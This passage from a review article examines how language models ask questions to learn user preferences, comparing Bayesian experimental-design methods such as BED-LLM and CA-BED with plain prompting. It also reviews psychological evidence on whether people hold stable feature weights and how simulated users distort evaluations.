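2. The model estimates how likely each hypothesis makes each past answer. The program drops any hypothesis that gives a past answer a probability below 0.2 and treats the rest as equally likely.
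3. The model writes 15 questions that should divide the remaining hypotheses into roughly equal groups.
4. The program calculates the EIG of each question from the model's answer probabilities and asks the best one.

The second step is necessary because the model often suggests candidates that contradict earlier answers. In one game, the answers showed that the person was male and associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini still suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Models also tend to repeat a few famous names, so BED-LLM has the model generate the whole batch at once and gives every remaining name the same probability.

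This filter is a crude version of Bayes' rule. Ben, the news reader from the earlier example, picks the article about the actor running for the senate with probability 0.198, so one such choice would make BED-LLM discard him. If his probability were 0.21, BED-LLM would keep him and give him the same weight as Ana. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the reader is Ben would be about 0.26 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.

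For the fourth step, BED-LLM uses the full formula for EIG. Choudhury and colleagues show why with invented figures for a game in which the model tries to identify a famous man. Asking whether he is European gives 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80 bits. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gives only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 bits, because the answer would be hard to guess even if the model knew who he was. A method that scored questions only by how unpredictable their answers are would rate the two about equally.

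### Results on twenty questions

The table shows the percentage of games in which each model identified the target, first with plain prompting and then with BED-LLM. Each category had 100 targets, and another copy of the same model answered the questions.

| | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44 → 88 | 30 → 72 | 26 → 49 |
| GPT-4o | 45 → 93 | 45 → 86 | 34 → 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 63 | 10 → 58 | 10 → 26 |
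| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 → 79 | 33 → 55 | 34 → 55 |
| Mistral Large | 33 → 95 | 19 → 91 | 26 → 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45 → 95 | 32 → 84 | 32 → 62 |

BED-LLM did best in every case, usually by much more than the standard errors, which were up to 5 points. It also kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers, which matters because real people won't answer exactly as the questioning model predicts.

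Choudhury and colleagues also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Averaging their results over the 18 combinations of model and category gives these success rates:

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 30% |
| Plain prompting with a written reasoning step | 40% |
| Model picks from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 39% |
| Program picks the question with the least predictable answer | 58% |
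| BED-LLM without the filter | 27% |
| Complete BED-LLM | 71% |

The calculation helped: with the same kind of hypotheses and candidate questions, the success rate was 71% when the program chose the question and 39% when the model chose. Without the filter, however, the calculation did not help. If half the hypotheses contradict what the user has said, a question that divides them neatly may reveal nothing new.

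### Results on film preferences

For films, each hypothesis is a paragraph describing someone's taste. OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 true profiles from real people's film ratings, and a language model answered as each person. BED-LLM asked five multiple-choice questions. It chose each one from eight candidates, using at least five possible profiles. After every answer, the questioning model recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

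BED-LLM's recommendations received higher ratings than those from plain prompting for every model tested, though Choudhury and colleagues show the ratings only in charts. They describe plain prompting as a stronger competitor here than in the game Twenty Questions. BED-LLM's advantage was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user came from different model families. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than plain prompting, perhaps because even someone who knows a person well would find many questions about their taste hard to answer.

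The ratings are weak evidence about real preferences. The profiles came from real people, but the test didn't check the recommendations against those people's own ratings. Widely liked films might also score well with many profiles, which would reduce the benefit of good questions.

### Correcting for overconfidence

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) reduces the damage from overconfident estimates by multiplying each of the model's probabilities by 0.7 and adding 0.3. If the model gives an answer zero probability under some hypothesis, that answer then cuts the hypothesis to 30% of its previous weight relative to one that fits perfectly, so later answers can raise it again.

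In the film example, this correction would fix only part of the problem. After a yes to watching alone, the program would give the drama fan a probability of 0.74, which is closer to the correct 0.6 than 0.95 was. But it would still ask the wrong question, the one about watching alone, because that question would have an EIG of 0.18 bits, compared with 0.11 for the slow film. The correction moves all the estimates by the same rule, so it can't identify which one came from a stereotype.

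CA-BED also looks ahead, scoring a question partly by the follow-up questions it would allow. Arnould and colleagues tested it on two guessing games but not on preferences. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it raised the success rate on twenty questions from 58% to 83%, and on murder mysteries with five suspects from 28% to 46%. The correction seems to account for most of the gain on twenty questions. An older method that also looks ahead but treats answers as certain scored 60%, and adding the correction and a lower threshold for stopping raised its score to 90%.

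When Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to a stronger reasoning model, it solved 95% of the murder mysteries from the plain-prompting conversations but only 43% from CA-BED's. They suggest the gap arises because plain prompting often tests a guess directly, which makes the solution easier to infer. So DeepSeek had obtained enough information in most of the plain-prompting conversations but couldn't use it. A program that keeps track of the answers may help such a model more than one that improves its questions.

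### Do these systems represent feature weights?

None of the four systems keeps a weight for each feature. The shopping system has a list of ten possible products, and CA-BED has a list of possible objects or suspects. PEBOL has a separate utility for each item. It counts each yes about equally, so an item's utility depends on how many of the user's stated preferences it matches, regardless of how strongly the user holds them.

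BED-LLM's film profiles can describe the strength of a preference in words, but the program can't read a trade-off from them. One profile might describe both Ana and Ben as liking science best, then politics, then celebrity news. The program could tell them apart only if the model happened to write profiles that distinguished them. BED-LLM can add profiles during the conversation, whereas the shopping system and CA-BED can't consider anything outside their lists. Even so, five paragraphs cover very few of the ways people weigh features.

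The housing study by Eichelbeck and colleagues comes closest to using weights. Its program turns the language model's ranking into weights and uses them to make five artificial choices between homes. It then fits a flexible utility function to these choices and the tenant's answers. The function's inputs are six numbers that a neural network compresses from a home's twelve features, so it has no separate weight for rent that a developer could inspect. For each question, the program pairs homes to maximize the expected utility of the better one, rather than to reduce uncertainty about the tenant.

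Choudhury and colleagues accept that OPEN's explicit weights can work well when a problem is well defined, but think it would be hard to specify such a model for larger, more open-ended problems. Another option is to keep the open-ended questions but take the answer probabilities from a statistical model. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) estimates what kind of user is answering, then asks about the criterion that would most reduce uncertainty about that user.

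### What does the calculation cost?

With 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of answer probabilities for every question it asks, plus the checks on past answers. With Qwen2.5 72B, it took about 2 hours 29 minutes to run on all 100 animals, compared with 26 minutes for plain prompting and 45 minutes for letting the model pick from the same kind of candidates. PEBOL must compare every item with every answer, which would be slow for a catalogue of thousands.

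Computing the question outside the model can take much longer when the model reasons. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which trains a model to choose informative questions itself, reports that BED-LLM took 2,376 seconds per game, compared with 39 seconds for the trained model.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues argue that saving the user's time is worth the extra computation, which should become cheaper. The argument is more convincing for choosing a home than tonight's film. If each question takes a minute to compute, many people would probably rather answer two ordinary questions than wait for one good one.

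Choosing the order of the questions also helps little when the system can ask about everything. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to turn incomplete planning problems into code and ask for missing numbers, such as the cost of overtime. Asking first about the numbers that most affected the solution had no clear benefit. The simulated user always supplied the exact number, and the system could ask up to 30 questions but needed fewer than six on average.

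### Does the gain shrink as models improve?

The older results are mixed on whether stronger models benefit less. BED-LLM helped GPT-4o about as much as GPT-4o-mini. It helped the larger Llama less than the smaller one on animals and celebrities, but slightly more on things. PEBOL's lead was smaller over Gemini Pro than over GPT-3.5, but that comparison was unfair because PEBOL itself still used GPT-3.5 to write its questions.

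CA-BED's results suggest that stronger models benefit less from outside calculation. On twenty questions, CA-BED raised GPT-5.4-nano from 29% to 82% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 61% to 83%. Both ended at almost the same level, so the calculation mostly made up for how badly the weaker model played without it.

Other groups have also found smaller gains from BED-LLM than Choudhury and colleagues did. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) reports that BED-LLM raised success by 9 to 16 percentage points in three of four tests with small Qwen models. In the fourth, with Qwen2.5 14B on animals, success fell from 35% to 26%.

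The strongest evidence that the gain shrinks comes from models that reason before they ask. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that larger models, especially those that reasoned step by step, asked more informative questions and solved guessing games in fewer turns. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* reported that BED-LLM was only modestly better than a reasoning model alone, and in some domains was worse than the same model without reasoning. The large gains of 2025 are therefore a poor predictor of how much BED-LLM would improve a current model. But most of this evidence comes from games with a single right answer, and a model that has learned to identify a hidden animal may still be poor at finding out how much a traveller would pay to avoid a stopover.

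## Do people have stable weights for a model to find?

Most of the simulated users in these experiments had fixed preferences before the conversation began, and the flight buyers and film viewers normally chose by adding up each option's weighted features. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people choose this way. When people don't, even a perfect procedure for finding weights would predict some of their choices wrongly.

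### Why linear utility often works

Several main approaches to conjoint analysis assume, at least implicitly, that people weigh every feature and add up the results, as Banavar and Bansak (2026) point out in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*. Researchers have used such models in marketing, health care and transport.

A linear model can predict choices well even for someone who never computes a weighted sum. For example, a person might choose between two options by the most important feature on which they differ and ignore the rest, a rule psychologists call Take the Best. If each option either has or lacks each of four features, a linear model with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 makes the same choices, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. Someone who just counts each option's good points chooses like a linear model with equal weights.

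Banavar and Bansak estimated how many people use each rule. Participants made 30 choices in each of three areas: which immigrant to admit to the United States, which Senate candidate to support and which climate policy to adopt. Every feature had two values. A Bayesian program classified each person as adding up weights, counting, using Take the Best or guessing. When the two options differed on every feature, it classified 54% of people as using Take the Best and 30% as adding up weights. When the options could share features, the figures were 45% and 40%. Most people's classification changed from one area to another.

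A ranking of the features, along with the preferred value of each, is enough to describe someone who uses Take the Best on features like these. The extra information in Ana's and Ben's weights, their exact sizes, matters only for people who make trade-offs.

### A choice that no weights reproduce

Linear utility fails when people use cutoffs, such as the Chicago traveller's $400 limit. In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed that people often choose by elimination. They drop every option that lacks some desired property, then do the same with another property until one option is left. The reference entry *Elimination by aspects* describes a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews. Tversky's version is probabilistic, so the same person may eliminate options in a different order next time.

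Suppose a traveller rules out any flight over $400 and takes the fastest of the rest.

| | Slower flight | Faster flight | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | $300, 5 hours | $390, 4 hours | Faster |
| Return | $320, 5 hours | $410, 4 hours | Slower |

In both pairs, the faster flight costs $90 more and saves an hour. With linear utility, her first choice means that she values an hour at more than $90, and her second means that she values it at less, so no weights on price and duration can fit both choices. The Bradley–Terry model must give the faster flight the same probability in each pair, and the best fit to these two choices is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

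Adding a feature for "costs more than $400" would solve the problem. A language model could suggest that feature if the traveller mentioned her limit, whereas a system with a fixed list of features would treat her second choice as a mistake.

Some evidence against utility models has held up less well. Tversky reported in 1969 that people's choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single utility function allows. But McCausland and Marley (2013) note that better statistical analyses strongly suggest his conclusion was premature.

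### Does the question change the weights?

A stronger objection is that people may work out their preferences while answering, so the form of the question affects the result. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, found that people often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They later repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with this pair among the bets:

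- **The safer bet** gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- **The long shot** gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

The two bets, a safer one and a long shot, are each worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But among those who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price to sell the long shot, according to Slovic's review *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, so that amount affects their prices more than their choices.

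Slovic also describes a road-safety experiment. When people chose between two programmes, 67% preferred the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied the same preference. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the most important feature more weight when they are telling options apart than when they are making them equal.

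Economists tried hard to eliminate the reversals between bets. Cash incentives and careful instructions failed, but two groups succeeded with markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Reversals also fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes instead of money. So people can become consistent, but they have little chance to do so in a five-minute chat about flights.

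People's choices can disagree with the prices they give, so a system that learns from pairwise choices may find different weights from one that asks about money, even if both interpret the answers perfectly. This also affects how to interpret the inconsistency that Ford and colleagues found in models' dollar judgements, because even a perfectly consistent model would make mistakes about a person whose choices and prices disagree.

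### Do the other options change the weights?

Under linear utility, adding a third option can't change which of the first two a person prefers. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this by asking about 1,600 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two, one obviously good and one obviously bad, widened the range of either pay or the number of tasks.

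When each contract included only pay and one kind of task, the wider range had no detectable effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. When each contract also included two other kinds of task, people put more weight on whichever feature had the wider range. They did the same with the simple contracts under time pressure.

*Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* (Somerville, 2022) found the opposite effect in a shopping experiment. People bought more when price increases widened the range of prices, as if each dollar now mattered less. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option made the average participant willing to pay about 17% more.

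A designer can't fix this by adding a feature such as a $400 limit, because the fixed contracts are identical in both lists. There is also no simple correction, because the effect can go either way. A recommender that learns weights from pairs of flights could be wrong about the trade-offs the user makes when it shows them a page of twenty.

### How well do people know their own weights?

If people could report their weights accurately, a model could ask for them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine features, and then report how much weight they had put on each feature. The researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained each person's choices, allowing for people who used shortcuts.

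They also showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them to estimate that participant's weights accurately. The table gives the average correlation with the inferred weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| | The person's own report | An observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | not tested |
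| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 |

People did much better than the experts expected. The 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Full weighted adding best described just 40% of people across the studies. People were worse at reporting their method of choosing than their weights, and 35% to 47% identified the method correctly.

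*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) reported weaker results for parents choosing schools. Across seven features, the average correlation between the importance parents stated and the weight inferred from their choices was only 0.39, with a range of 0.11 to 0.64.

However, the two studies measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person across the nine features. If everyone cares more about a home's size than its kitchen and says so, this correlation will be high even if nobody can tell whether they care about size more than their neighbours do. The school study calculated a correlation for each feature across parents, which shows whether parents who say they care more about a feature really give it more weight. This second measure is closer to what a model needs to tell Ana from Ben. The comparison with observers in the study by Morris and colleagues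 partly addresses this problem, since the observers had the same general knowledge but did worse.

Poor knowledge of weights doesn't always lead to poor predictions. Using the parents' stated weights instead of the inferred ones would have changed the predicted choice in only 16% of 2,828 cases.

### What happens if a model simply asks?

A buyer might tell a shopping assistant that price accounts for 70% of the decision. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows how such an answer can mislead. In its example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other features a weight of 0.1. A program scales every feature so that the best available car gets 10 and the worst gets 0.

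| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total with the stated weights | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total with partly adjusted weights | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Total with fully adjusted weights | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The program recommends the Cavalier, which saves $200 but isn't better than the Accord at anything else. The buyer probably weighted price with the usual range of car prices in mind, but the program applied that weight to a difference of $200. The weights that models write have the same problem with scale. The adjusted totals use weights that Monat calculated to correct for this. The last row adjusts them fully for the narrow range of prices. The row above makes 62% of the adjustment, and the Cavalier still wins by a small margin.

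People find this adjustment difficult, and in the experiments that Monat reviews they often made less than half of it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) found that the size of the adjustment depends on how the question is asked. People who rated importance directly took almost no account of the range. Those who considered the step from the worst available value to the best, or stated a trade-off, adjusted more, but still too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* found that weights estimated by regression were less biased than those from direct ratios.

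So with people, as with models, it is safer to ask about a trade-off, such as paying $200 more for the Accord, than to ask how important a feature is. Timing may matter too. The participants in the study by Morris and colleagues had just made 100 choices, and the researchers had told them to notice how they were choosing. A new user asked at the start of a chat has no such experience, so a model might get better answers by offering a few choices first and then asking what mattered.

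### How simulated users distort the results

A simulated user who follows fixed rules, like the one in the film task, is easier to question than a person and can make a model look better than it is. Simulated users may also be more helpful than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start, varied less and pushed back less when something went wrong. Many of the models also gave the assistant higher ratings than people did.

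Simulated users can also make a model look worse, as the flight buyers with unusual tastes did. Other simulated users didn't mention a preference that a person might have brought up unprompted. The simulated film viewers had eight separate weights, but many people may use only one or two features. If someone cares about only one of eight features, three well-chosen pairwise questions can identify it, because each answer can rule out half of the remaining features.

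*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulation underestimated how well assistants did on hard tasks and overestimated how well they did on moderately difficult ones. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The tasks were in retail service, so the errors may be larger or smaller for preference questions.

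Checking that a simulated user follows its instructions doesn't solve the problem. *UserProxyBench* (2026) runs this kind of check and states that it doesn't measure how realistically the simulated user imitates a person. Checks can also miss bias. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one assistant more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the assistants' scores and ranks, but none of the three sets of checks examined in the paper detected the bias.

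### Finding preferences or helping to form them

If people partly construct their preferences during an interview, the interviewer has some responsibility for the result. Slovic quotes an argument that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". This means breaking a decision into its parts and helping people think through the trade-offs. The examples and explanations in CoShop provide some of this help.

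*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "construction" differently, to mean building a system's description of a person's preferences. The system assumes that the person already has a fixed preference model and tries to infer it. It asks pairwise questions and estimates a posterior with the Bradley–Terry model. It chooses each question by exploring possible sequences of later questions and answers, so it can pick a question mainly for the follow-ups it allows. The paper tests the system in computational experiments, which can't show whether its questions help people form preferences.

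A shrinking posterior could be misleading in this kind of system. Suppose the early questions draw a traveller's attention to price, and she then answers the rest by looking for the cheapest flight. The posterior will narrow around a high weight on price, just as much as it would if she had cared mainly about price all along.

### What a better human test would record

A test with people should first measure how consistent they are, by showing some pairs twice with other questions in between. Suppose people make the same choice both times for 80% of the repeated pairs. If every pair is equally difficult and the two answers are independent, a person picks their usual favourite with probability q, where q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8. Then q is about 0.89, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 89% of the time. In the flight experiment, people's choices often didn't match the preferences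 they had just reported, but without repeated choices, we can't tell how much of the mismatch came from inconsistent choices and how much from inaccurate reports.

The test should also record the language model's predictions before it asks any questions, the person's stated weights before and after the interview, and the language model's estimate of those weights. Some of the final choices should come from pairs and others from longer lists with a wider range of prices. A few trade-off questions about the same options would show whether weights learned from choices also predict what people say they would pay. The researchers could then fit a linear model and a model with cutoffs to each person's choices, and see whether the language model fails mainly with people whose choices the linear model doesn't fit.

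The group comparison in the GATE study is not enough to show whether the interview changes preferences. To find out, researchers would need to collect choices from the same people before the interview, immediately after it and perhaps a week later. They could separate the effect of the questions from ordinary changes of mind by randomly assigning people to pairwise questions, open-ended questions or no interview.
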